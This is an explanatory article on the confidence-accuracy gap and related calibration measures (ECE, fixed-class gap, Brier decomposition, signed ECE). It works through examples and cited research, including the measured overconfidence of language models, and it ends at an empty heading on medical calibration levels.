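# The confidence-accuracy gap: what mean confidence minus accuracy says about a classifier's reliability

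## What is the confidence-accuracy gap, and which probabilities go into it?

A classifier is a program that chooses one of a fixed set of answers for each case it receives, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or option A, B, C or D for an exam question. Many classifiers also give a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the chosen answer is correct. The confidence-accuracy gap is the average confidence over a set of cases minus the share of answers that were correct. A classifier with an average confidence of 90% that gets 80% of its answers right has a gap of 0.10, which means it is overconfident on average. A negative gap means a classifier is underconfident on average.

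Psychologists have applied this subtraction to people for decades, medical statisticians use a similar calculation to check risk models, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks and chatbots. They all subtract an average outcome from an average prediction, but the probabilities they use differ. Two researchers can therefore get different results for the same classifier, even with opposite signs, without either having made a mistake.

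### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Take n cases whose correct answers someone already knows. For case i, let cᵢ be the confidence and let aᵢ be the correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

mean confidence = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

accuracy = (1/n) Σ aᵢ

gap = mean confidence − accuracy = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)

A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum, and a right answer at the same confidence subtracts 0.1. A single answer therefore almost never contributes zero, but the contributions can cancel. Ten answers at 0.9, nine of them right, contribute 0.9 once and −0.1 nine times, for a total of zero.

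The gap is at most 1, which happens when a classifier is certain every time and wrong every time. Its lowest value depends on the number of possible answers, K. The German AI organisation appliedAI notes in its overview of calibration that the largest of K probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 1/K. Its example of an accurate but badly calibrated classifier is always right, with a confidence barely above 1/K. That classifier's gap is about 1/K − 1, which is −0.5 with two possible answers and −0.9 with ten.

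Calibration is a stricter condition than a zero gap. A classifier is calibrated if, at every confidence level c, a share c of the answers given with that confidence is correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct, to use the example Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Plotting accuracy against confidence produces the calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, which is the diagonal for a calibrated classifier. Answers are right less often than their confidence implies where the curve runs below the diagonal, and more often where it runs above. The same classifier can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.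 "Overconfidence" in those notes describes a region of the curve, whereas the confidence-accuracy gap is a single number for the whole set of cases.

With real data there is a practical obstacle. Confidence can take any value, so hardly any two cases share exactly the same one, and nobody can measure the accuracy "at confidence 0.8137". The usual remedy is to cut the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and to compute, for each bin m with nₘ cases in it, the average confidence confₘ and the accuracy accₘ. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is then

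ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Unlike the confidence-accuracy gap, it requires the analyst to choose a number of bins. Valdenegro-Toro mentions the square root of n as a rule of thumb and adds that no best value exists.

ECE is easy to confuse with the gap because Guo and colleagues describe the quantity it estimates as the "difference in expectation between confidence and accuracy", which also describes the gap. But their formula takes the absolute value of the difference at each confidence level, so ECE is never negative and never smaller than the gap's absolute value.

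### A worked example

Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 cases and uses only two confidence levels.

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Mean confidence is (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.75. Accuracy is 650 / 1,000 = 0.65. The gap is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10.

Summing case by case gives the same result. The 400 right answers at 0.9 contribute −0.1 each and the 100 wrong ones 0.9 each, for a total of 50. The 250 right answers at 0.6 contribute −0.4 each and the 250 wrong ones 0.6 each, for another 50. The sum is 100 over 1,000 cases, or 0.1 per case. That 100 is the difference between the 750 right answers expected from the confidences and the 650 the classifier got.

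For ECE, each confidence level falls into its own bin, and each bin holds half the cases, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. ECE equals the gap here because confidence exceeds accuracy at both levels.

### The chosen answer and the fixed class

So far the probability in question has been that of the answer the classifier chose. Many models are built to give the probability of one named event instead: that a tumour is malignant, that a borrower will default, that it will rain. A user of such a model may never turn the probability into a yes or a no. The natural check is then to average the predicted probabilities of the event and subtract how often the event occurred. That difference is the fixed-class gap. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of the event in case i, and yᵢ is 1 when the event occurred and 0 when it did not,

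fixed-class gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The formula for the fixed-class gap looks like the one for the chosen-answer gap, but its inputs are different. With two possible answers, a classifier that gives the event a probability of 0.1 chooses "no event" with a confidence of 0.9. The fixed-class gap uses the 0.1, and the chosen-answer gap uses the 0.9. appliedAI explains the difference by deriving several yes-or-no classifiers from the original one. One predicts whether the chosen answer is right, and another for each class k predicts whether the case belongs to k. Each of these classifiers has its own calibration curve.

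Neither gap implies anything about the other, as two examples show. In both, the classifier gives the event a probability of 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.1 in the other half. The examples differ only in the event's true rates.

| Case | Predicted event probability | True event rate | Chosen answer | Confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | event | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | no event | 0.9 | 0.7 |
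| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | event | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | no event | 0.9 | 1.0 |

In case A, the average predicted probability is 0.5 and the event occurs half the time, so the fixed-class gap is 0. But the chosen answers all have a confidence of 0.9 and only 70% of them are right, so the chosen-answer gap is 0.2.

In case B the average prediction is again 0.5, but the event occurs in only 40% of cases, so the fixed-class gap is 0.1. The chosen answers are right in 80% of cases in one half and 100% in the other, so accuracy is 90%. Every answer has a confidence of 0.9, so the chosen-answer gap is 0 and the classifier meets the definition of calibrated. Yet its event probabilities, which a doctor might read as risks, are 10 points too high in both halves.

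A line of algebra explains the pattern. When the classifier chooses "no event", confidence minus correctness is (1 − p) − (1 − y), which is −(p − y): the same error with its sign reversed. Let u be the part of the fixed-class gap that comes from cases where the classifier chose "event", and v the part from cases where it chose "no event". Then

fixed-class gap = u + v

chosen-answer gap = u − v

In case A, u is 0.1 and v is −0.1. In case B, both are 0.05. Both gaps are zero only when u and v are both zero.

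The two gaps can also have opposite signs. For example, a screening model for a rare disease might never predict a risk as high as 0.5. It would then always choose "healthy", so u in the formulas is zero and one gap is the negative of the other. If the average predicted risk is 4% and 2% of patients have the disease, the model overestimates risk by 2 percentage points. Its average confidence in "healthy" is 96%, but that answer is right 98% of the time, so the chosen-answer gap is −0.02. A medical statistician would correctly report that the model overestimates risk, and a machine-learning researcher would correctly report that it is underconfident.

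With more than two classes, each class has its own fixed-class gap. These gaps add up to zero because the predicted probabilities sum to 1 and each example has exactly one correct class. If a model overestimates one class on average, it must therefore underestimate at least one other. The chosen-answer gap can be large and positive even when every fixed-class gap is zero, as case A shows. From here on, "the gap" means the chosen-answer gap.

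### Softmax outputs and stated percentages

In a neural network the confidence usually comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw score for each possible answer, the logit, and softmax turns the logits z₁ … z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the answer with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For three answers with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the prediction. Nothing in the formula makes the confidence match how often the network is right. That match has to come from training, and it can be poor. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers, the old five-layer LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small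 pictures in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

Another way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it for a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. On multiple-choice questions, they asked each model for the probability of every option, rescaled the numbers if they did not sum to 1, and took the option with the highest probability as the answer. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a gap of 0.09.

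In one of those question sets, HaluEval, the models instead received ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each was to be correct. "Accuracy" on this set was the share of supplied answers that were true, 52.12%, regardless of how the model responded. The resulting score is also called overconfidence, but it is a fixed-class gap for the event "this answer is true". A model that stated 90% for every true answer and 10% for every false one would have a fixed-class gap of almost zero on HaluEval. If anything below 50% were instead treated as a verdict of "false", the same model would be right every time at a confidence of 90%, and its chosen-answer gap would be −0.10. The pooled figures of 88% and 79% cover all the question sets, so they presumably mix the two kinds of gap.

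Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a set in which the actual probability that a guess is correct can replace observed correctness. Each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. US life tables supply the actual probability, which avoids the noise of individual outcomes. Claude Haiku 3, the most overconfident model on this set, stated an average probability of 79.8%, while the actual average was 53.0%.

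A model's stated percentages can differ from its softmax outputs, even on the same questions, so the gap measured with one is weak evidence about the gap measured with the other.

### The history of the measure and its names

Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, trace the study of confidence and accuracy to experiments on people's senses in the 1880s, including one by Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow in 1884. Many of the early experimenters recorded confidence on a letter scale, from *a* for certain to *d* for a guess. Letters cannot be averaged and compared with a percentage of right answers, so the experimenters could compare confidence with accuracy only at the two ends of the scale, where "guess" should mean 50% and "certain" 100%. In 1957 J. K. Adams showed people 40 words in brief flashes under varying light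 and had them state their confidence as a percentage. They were clearly underconfident.

The subtraction in its present form goes back at least to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, whom Baranski and Petrusic credit for the measure "over/underconfidence". Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports two of their results. People judging the origin of children's drawings were 68% confident on average and 53% correct, a gap of 0.15. People predicting stock movements were 65% confident and 47% correct, a gap of 0.18.

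Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, define overconfidence as mean confidence minus the proportion correct. Their 71 subjects answered 200 two-option general-knowledge questions. Men got 66% right with a mean confidence of 0.76, and women got 62% right with a mean confidence of 0.72, so the gap was 0.10 for both groups despite the difference in knowledge.

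About half of the subjects also read long instructions about two invented judges, Paul and Baruch. Each judge answers 100 questions with a mean confidence of 0.72 and gets 72 right, so both have a gap of zero. Paul is right 50% of the time when he says 0.5, 60% when he says 0.6, and so on up to 100% at 1.0. Baruch is right 60% of the time at 0.5 and only 80% at 1.0. The instructions describe Paul as perfectly calibrated and Baruch as not well calibrated. Psychologists thus distinguished calibration from a zero gap early on, and they reported a separate calibration score alongside over/underconfidence. This score squares the difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, whereas ECE takes the absolute value.

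Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, warned that some common analyses of such data confuse psychological effects with unavoidable statistical ones. Michael and colleagues cite that paper as the source of the formula they apply to language models. They add the formula because ECE does not show the direction of the error.

In medicine the measure is called "mean calibration" or "calibration-in-the-large". Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, say it compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, which makes it the fixed-class gap. They rank it as the least demanding of four levels of calibration. Baranski and Petrusic, however, equate calibration-in-the-large with over/underconfidence, which is the chosen-answer gap. The two usages agree only when the predicted event is "my answer is right", which is true of the psychologists'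 experiments but not of predicting risk in a hospital.

Medical papers also calculate the gap in different ways. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, a 2024 methods paper, subtracts the average prediction from the observed proportion, so overestimation gives a negative number. It also offers the ratio of observed to expected events, which is more informative when events are rare. If the predicted risk is 2% and the actual risk is 1%, the difference is only −0.01, but the ratio of 0.5 shows that the model predicts twice as many events as occur.

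Theoretical computer scientists studying fairness arrived at the same condition. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) call a predictor accurate in expectation if E[y] = E[p(x)], where p(x) is the prediction for case x and y is the outcome. They measure violations by the absolute difference, which doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low on average. Their main subject, multiaccuracy, requires the average prediction within each of many groups of people to be close to the share of members who experience the outcome. When the only group is the whole population, multiaccuracy reduces to accuracy in expectation.

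The names are used even less consistently outside the research literature. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, asked people for answers and confidence ratings and gave each person a "calibration score", which is confidence minus the percentage correct. BIT classed scores between −5 and +5 as "well-calibrated", and about one respondent in five fell in that range. Baruch, who is wrong on a fifth of the answers he is certain of, would score 0 and be classed as well-calibrated.

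## How is the gap related to calibration error?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the absolute gap, because overconfidence and underconfidence at different confidence levels cancel in the gap but not in ECE. ECE exceeds the absolute gap by exactly twice the amount that cancels.

### The lower bound and its proof

Let w(c) be the share of cases with confidence c, and let r(c) be the accuracy among them, which is the height of the calibration curve at c. The calibration error at c is c − r(c), which is positive where the classifier is overconfident.

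The average of the levels c, weighted by w(c), is the mean confidence. The average of r(c) with the same weights is the overall accuracy, because the right answers at the separate levels add up to all the right answers. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = Σ w(c) · [c − r(c)]

ECE has the same form, with an absolute value around each error:

ECE = Σ w(c) · |c − r(c)|

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Hence

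|gap| ≤ ECE

If confidence varies continuously, expectations replace the sums, the averaging step becomes the law of total expectation, and Jensen's inequality for the absolute value replaces the triangle inequality.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give this proof for language models that judge another model's answers by stating the probability that each is correct. Their inequality therefore concerns the fixed-class gap for the event "this answer is correct". The argument is the same, but the predicted probability replaces confidence and the event's rate replaces accuracy. If a judge's scores average 0.80 and only 60% of the answers are correct, its calibration error is at least 0.20, whatever the shape of its calibration curve.

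The inequality gives a lower bound on calibration error but no upper bound. Afrin and Shihab therefore use it only to reject corrections. Their test can show that a correction fitted on one task leaves too much calibration error on another, but they write that "non-rejection is not approval", since a correction that passes may still leave too much error.

### Squared errors and the Brier score

Some researchers square the errors instead of taking absolute values. The square root of the average squared error is the root-mean-square calibration error. It is never smaller than ECE, because the average of some squares is at least the square of their average. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove a general version: raising the errors to a higher power before averaging, and then taking the matching root, never lowers the result. The limit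 of this process is the largest error at any level. In order of size,

|gap| ≤ ECE ≤ root-mean-square calibration error ≤ largest error

This chain links the gap to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. At a level with confidence c and accuracy r, a share r of the answers contributes (1 − c)² each and the rest contribute c² each. Their average is

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r)

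Averaging over all levels splits the Brier score into a calibration term, the average of (c − r)², and a remainder, the average of r(1 − r). The calibration term is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, and psychologists reported it as the calibration score alongside over/underconfidence. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives such a split for any proper scoring rule, meaning any score whose expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. It also divides the remainder into the information lost when a model reduces a case to a single score and the uncertainty that would remain even given all the case's features.

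From the chain, the squared gap is at most the calibration term. The exact relation is the usual one between a mean and a mean square:

calibration term = gap² + variance of the errors across levels

In the first worked example, confidence was 0.10 too high at both levels. Because the excess is the same at each level, its variance is zero and the calibration term equals the squared gap, 0.01. The whole Brier score is 0.215, so a gap of ten percentage points can account for less than a twentieth of the score, and someone who looks only at the total could easily miss it.

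### The effect of bins

In practice ECE comes from bins, and the same inequality governs what happens when an analyst changes them. Let Sₘ be the sum of confidence minus correctness over the cases in bin m. Multiplying a bin's error by its share of the cases gives Sₘ/n, so

binned ECE = (1/n) Σ |Sₘ|

With a single bin, the sum runs over all the cases, so binned ECE equals the absolute gap. Splitting a bin into two, with sums S₁ and S₂, never lowers binned ECE, because the bin's contribution changes from |S₁ + S₂|/n to (|S₁| + |S₂|)/n, which cannot be smaller.

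*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the squared gap as a separate metric, "global squared bias", and describes it as equivalent to single-bin ECE, although single-bin ECE is strictly its square root. The review calls the metric crude because miscalibration in different parts of the curve can cancel out.

Positive and negative errors can cancel within a bin, just as they can across the whole dataset in the confidence-accuracy gap. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binned ECE cannot exceed the ECE of the underlying classifier for any choice of bins. It also gives an example of a classifier whose ECE is 1/2 but whose binned ECE with two bins is ε/4, where ε is a small number. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) attributes the underestimate to errors that alternate in sign within a bin, and *A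 Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives the corresponding inequality for squared errors.

This problem arises in practice with neural networks, whose confidences are often crowded near 1. Wenger and colleagues found that most of their image-recognition networks' confidences fell into one or two of 15 equal-width bins. With so few bins holding most of the confidences, the ECE is close to a one-bin ECE. In some of their experiments, using 15 bins underestimated the calibration error, and they used 100 bins instead.

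Using more bins can lower ECE, however, if the boundaries move. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins cuts each bin in half, so ECE can only rise or stay the same. Going from 10 to 15 moves some boundaries, so ECE can fall. For example, confidences of 0.68 and 0.72 are in different bins when there are 10 bins, but in the same bin when there are 15. Overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at the other therefore both add to ECE with 10 bins, but cancel with 15.

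At the other extreme, each case has its own bin. Binned ECE is then the average absolute difference between each case's confidence and correctness, and *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves that no binning can give a higher value. This maximum is a poor measure of calibration. A classifier that always answers with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its average absolute difference is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Very small bins add some of this excess to the estimate, which is one reason ECE tends to be too high on small samples.

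### Overconfident and underconfident parts

The inequality becomes an equation once the two directions of error have separate totals. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, define them as follows:

overconfident part = Σ w(c) · [c − r(c)], over the levels where c is above r(c)

underconfident part = Σ w(c) · [r(c) − c], over the levels where c is below r(c)

Neither part can be negative. Every level with an error belongs to exactly one of them, so

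ECE = overconfident part + underconfident part

gap = overconfident part − underconfident part

Berta and colleagues prove the equation for ECE, and the one for the gap follows from the definitions. The sum of two non-negative numbers is their absolute difference plus twice the smaller one, so

ECE = |gap| + 2 × the smaller part

In the gap, overconfidence at some confidence levels cancels underconfidence at others, and the amount that cancels is the smaller of the two. ECE and the absolute gap are equal exactly when nothing cancels, which happens when the calibration curve stays on one side of the diagonal at every confidence level the classifier uses. The curve may touch the diagonal, and its distance from it may vary. The condition is much stricter for the squared gap, which equals the calibration term of the Brier score only when the error is the same at every level.

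Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, found a real classifier that meets the condition, as far as bins can show. Laya Typed-Decisions is a small language model that answers questions about business records, such as whether to pay an invoice or hold it. Its accuracy, measured as agreement with a teacher model's answers, was 76.7%, and its gap was −0.214. Accuracy exceeded confidence in every occupied bin, so merging bins or moving their boundaries did not cancel any errors. ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width, and also with bins containing equal numbers of cases. Confidence could still exceed accuracy in part of a bin, but a large excess is unlikely because the different binnings gave the same ECE.

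The two equations also let us calculate the two parts from ECE and the gap. The larger part is half the sum of ECE and the absolute gap, and the smaller is half the difference between them. Nandakishore quotes an ECE of 0.144 and a gap of 0.023 for JEV, a commercial model, on the same benchmark. Its overconfident part is therefore about 0.08 and its underconfident part about 0.06.

For classifiers with two possible answers, the calibration error can depend on how cases are grouped. Berta and colleagues group them by the predicted probability of one fixed class, whereas the formulas above group them by confidence. In case B from the comparison of the two gaps, the event probabilities were 0.10 too high whether the classifier chose "event" or "no event". Grouping by event probability therefore gives overconfident and underconfident parts of 0.05 each and a calibration error of 0.10, while grouping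 by confidence gives a calibration error of 0.

Berta and colleagues estimate the overconfident and underconfident parts without bins. They fit a second model that predicts accuracy from the classifier's output, and use it to sort held-out cases by whether confidence looks too high or too low. To estimate the overconfident part, they add up confidence minus correctness over the cases that look overconfident and divide by the total number of cases, which gives those cases' contribution to the gap. The second model only has to identify whether confidence is too high or too low in each case, and its mistakes lower the estimate on average.

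### A zero gap with an ECE of 0.10

In the first worked example, 250 of the 500 answers at confidence 0.6 were right. Suppose instead that 350 were right and nothing else changed.

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Mean confidence is still 0.75. Accuracy is now 750 / 1,000 = 0.75, so the gap is 0. ECE is still 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The answers at 0.9 contribute 0.05 of overconfidence, and the answers at 0.6 contribute 0.05 of underconfidence. The calibration term of the Brier score is still 0.01, but all of it now comes from the variance of the gap across confidence levels.

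Changing only the number of right answers at 0.6 shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

| Correct at 0.6 | Overconfident part | Underconfident part | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 350 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The gap and ECE both fall as the number of right answers rises from 250 to 300. At 300, the answers with 0.6 confidence have no calibration error, and ECE is at its lowest. At 350, the gap is zero, but ECE is twice as high as at 300. Someone choosing among these four classifiers by the smallest absolute gap would pick the one with 350 right answers, although the one with 300 is better calibrated.

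### Signed ECE

Several researchers have proposed versions of ECE that keep the sign of the errors. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, remove the absolute value from the binned formula and call the result the signed expected calibration error:

signed ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · (accₘ − confₘ)

The bins have no effect on this sum. A bin's average confidence multiplied by its number of cases is the total confidence in the bin, and these totals add up to the total confidence over all cases. The same holds for right answers. So

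signed ECE = accuracy − mean confidence = −gap

for any number of bins, of any width. Seligmann and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a negative value means overconfidence. They used ten bins, but one would have given the same result. If two binnings produce different values, the calculation contains a mistake or uses the midpoints of the bins in place of the average confidences.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) credits a similar measure, the "expected signed calibration error", to Verhaeghe and colleagues, who proposed it for models that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For models with two classes, the formula uses the predicted probability of the condition and the share of patients who have it, so it sums to the fixed-class gap with its sign reversed.

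Seligmann et al. and Sumler et al. both warn that the signed measure can be near zero for a miscalibrated model. Seligmann et al. always report ordinary ECE with it, although they found that most of their models were either almost always overconfident or almost always underconfident. Sumler et al. also recommend using the two measures together.

The additive property is useful because it holds for any grouping of the cases, not only for confidence bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which covers a separate evaluation of Laya, groups questions by type and number of options. Each group's gap, multiplied by its share of the questions, is its contribution to the pooled gap of 0.027. The largest contribution is 0.057, so the other groups together contribute −0.030. A breakdown like this shows where a small pooled gap comes from.

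Sumler and colleagues propose a signed score that multiplies each case's confidence minus correctness by the log-odds of the confidence, ln(c / (1 − c)). It does not reduce to the gap, because errors at high confidence count for more. The weight is about 2.2 at confidence 0.9 and 0.4 at 0.6. In the modified example the score is about 0.09, correctly indicating overconfidence at the higher level, which the gap does not reveal. The weights change which errors cancel but don't prevent cancellation, so a score of zero does not guarantee perfect calibration, although *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* equates the two. With half the answers at each level, accuracies of 88% at 0.9 and about 71% at 0.6 also give a score of roughly zero.

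### Confidence in wrong answers and doubt in right ones

Wenger and colleagues arrive at the lower bound by dividing the cases into wrong and right answers. They define two averages:

o = mean confidence in the wrong answers

u = mean doubt in the right answers, where doubt is 1 − confidence

Their theorem is

|o · P(wrong) − u · P(right)| ≤ ECE

The left-hand side is the absolute gap. To see this, write mean confidence as the contribution of the wrong answers plus that of the right ones:

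mean confidence = o · P(wrong) + (1 − u) · P(right)

Accuracy is P(right). Subtracting it leaves

gap = o · P(wrong) − u · P(right)

Wenger and colleagues draw a conclusion about perfect calibration: the odds of a right answer equal the ratio of o to u. But the derivation uses calibration only to make the left-hand side zero, and a zero gap is enough for that. If the gap is 0, then o · P(wrong) = u · P(right), and rearranging gives

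o / u = P(right) / P(wrong)

provided that u and P(wrong) are not zero.

The modified example shows this. Of its 250 wrong answers, 100 have confidence 0.9 and 150 have confidence 0.6, so o = (90 + 90) / 250 = 0.72. Of its 750 right answers, 400 have a doubt of 0.1 and 350 have a doubt of 0.4, so u = (40 + 140) / 750 = 0.24. The ratio 0.72 / 0.24 is 3, which equals the odds of a right answer, 0.75 / 0.25. The condition holds even though the classifier has an ECE of 0.10, so it cannot be used to test calibration.

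Wenger and colleagues call o "overconfidence" and u "underconfidence", but these differ from the two parts of ECE. In their example, a classifier that outputs the true probabilities and is right 75% of the time has o = 0.75 and u = 0.25, although it is perfectly calibrated. Both values are positive unless a classifier is certain whenever it is right or has zero confidence whenever it is wrong, so positive values alone don't indicate a fault.

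The two pairs of numbers are related all the same. If each case forms a group of its own, every wrong answer counts as overconfident and every right answer as underconfident. The overconfident part is then o · P(wrong) and the underconfident part is u · P(right). For the modified example, the three ways of grouping the cases give:

| Grouping | Overconfident part | Underconfident part | Difference (the gap) | Sum |
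|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By confidence level | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each case alone | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.36 |

Splitting predictions into finer groups raises the overconfidence and underconfidence totals by the same amount, so their difference, the gap, stays the same. Their sum grows from the absolute gap with all predictions in one group, to ECE with predictions binned by confidence, to the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness with each prediction in its own group.

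## What does a zero gap guarantee?

If the gap is zero over a set of cases, the number of wrong answers equals the sum of the doubts, where doubt is 1 − confidence. More generally, the definition of the gap gives

number of errors = Σ (1 − cᵢ) + n × gap

If a classifier answers 10,000 cases with a mean confidence of 0.92, its confidences imply 800 errors. With a gap of zero it makes 800 errors, and with a gap of 0.03 it makes 1,100. These counts are the same whether every answer has a confidence of 0.92 or the confidences range from 0.5 to 1 with that mean. We cannot tell from the total which answers are wrong.

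### Planning with the total

A zero gap lets you calculate the number of errors from the mean confidence. This adds nothing for the cases on which someone measured the gap, because that person has already counted the errors. It is useful when the gap is zero for a whole population, such as all the invoices a company receives, and new cases come from that population. If the population's mean confidence is 92%, for example, the expected number of errors in 10,000 new cases is 800. If those cases are independent random draws, about 95% of such batches will contain between 750 and 850 errors. The zero gap by itself implies nothing about cases from a different population.

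The expected number of errors is enough for some decisions. If customers report every error and a clerk needs 15 minutes to correct each one, the company needs about 200 hours of clerks' time per batch. If each error costs $50, the company should budget $40,000.

The budget can be wrong if some errors cost more than others. Suppose the classifier is overconfident on large invoices and underconfident on small ones. The company then sees the expected number of errors, but more of them are on large invoices than expected, so its losses exceed the budget.

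Insurers rely on a similar guarantee, which Wüthrich (2026) discusses in *The Balance Property*. A pricing model has the balance property if the total price it assigns to the policies used to fit it equals the total loss on those policies. This is the insurer's version of a zero fixed-class gap, with prices replacing predicted probabilities and claims replacing outcomes. It ensures that the overall price level is right for those policies, but not that any particular customer's price is right.

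### A bet at the stated confidence

Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on a classifier's answers. A ticket costs the stated confidence c and pays 1 if the answer is right. The buyer's profit on one ticket is a − c, so a buyer who takes one ticket on every answer makes

total profit = Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ) = −n × gap

With a zero gap the buyer breaks even, and the same is true with five tickets on every answer. But people often want to bet more when the classifier is more confident. Let s(c) be the number of tickets the buyer takes on an answer with confidence c. Using w(c) for the share of answers at that confidence and r(c) for their accuracy,

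average profit per answer = Σ w(c) · s(c) · [r(c) − c]

If the stake s(c) is the same at every confidence level, it factors out of the sum, leaving the gap with its sign reversed. If the stake varies, the errors at different levels get different weights and may not cancel. When the gap is zero, the average profit is minus the covariance between the stake and the calibration error c − r(c), so the buyer loses money on average by staking more where the classifier is overconfident.

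A classifier with a zero gap and an ECE of 0.10 gave 500 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 80% were right, and 500 at confidence 0.6, of which 70% were right. The gap was zero because overconfidence in the first group cancelled underconfidence in the second.

| Tickets per answer at 0.9 | Tickets per answer at 0.6 | Profit at 0.9 | Profit at 0.6 | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 50 | 0 |
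| 2 | 1 | −100 | 50 | −50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the last row, the bettor sells tickets at 0.9 instead of buying them. The profit of 100 on 1,000 answers is 0.10 per answer, which equals the ECE. Casacuberta and colleagues quote a standard result that ECE is the highest average profit a bettor can make by choosing a stake between −1 and 1 based on each prediction. The best strategy is to buy one ticket wherever accuracy is above confidence and sell one wherever it is below. A bettor who must use the same stake everywhere can make at most the absolute gap per answer.

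Insurance customers also choose their stakes, because they can decide whether to buy at the price offered. Suppose an insurer charges half of its customers $500 and the other half $300, and customers in both halves cost it $400 each on average, so it breaks even. If a competitor offers the first half a price of $420 and they leave, the insurer loses an average of $100 on each customer who stays. This is a form of adverse selection. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) recommends autocalibration as a protection. Autocalibration, which for probabilities is the same as calibration, requires that customers who pay the same premium cost the insurer that premium on average.

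Stakes can also depend on things the forecaster doesn't know. In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, Zhao and Ermon (2020) propose that forecasters insure their users with bets. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't, and the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if it works and to receive $6 if it fails. Either way she ends up with $4, her expected gain if the forecast is right. If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average.

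Other users stand to lose different amounts, so their bets differ in size and direction. A zero fixed-class gap therefore does not ensure that the forecaster breaks even. Someone who already knows that the product won't work could also bet just to collect the $6. To address this, Zhao and Ermon's forecaster states a range around each probability, which acts as a fee on the bet, and adjusts the range after each round based on past gains and losses. They prove that its average loss approaches zero in the long run, even against users who try to exploit it.

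### The four levels of calibration in medicine

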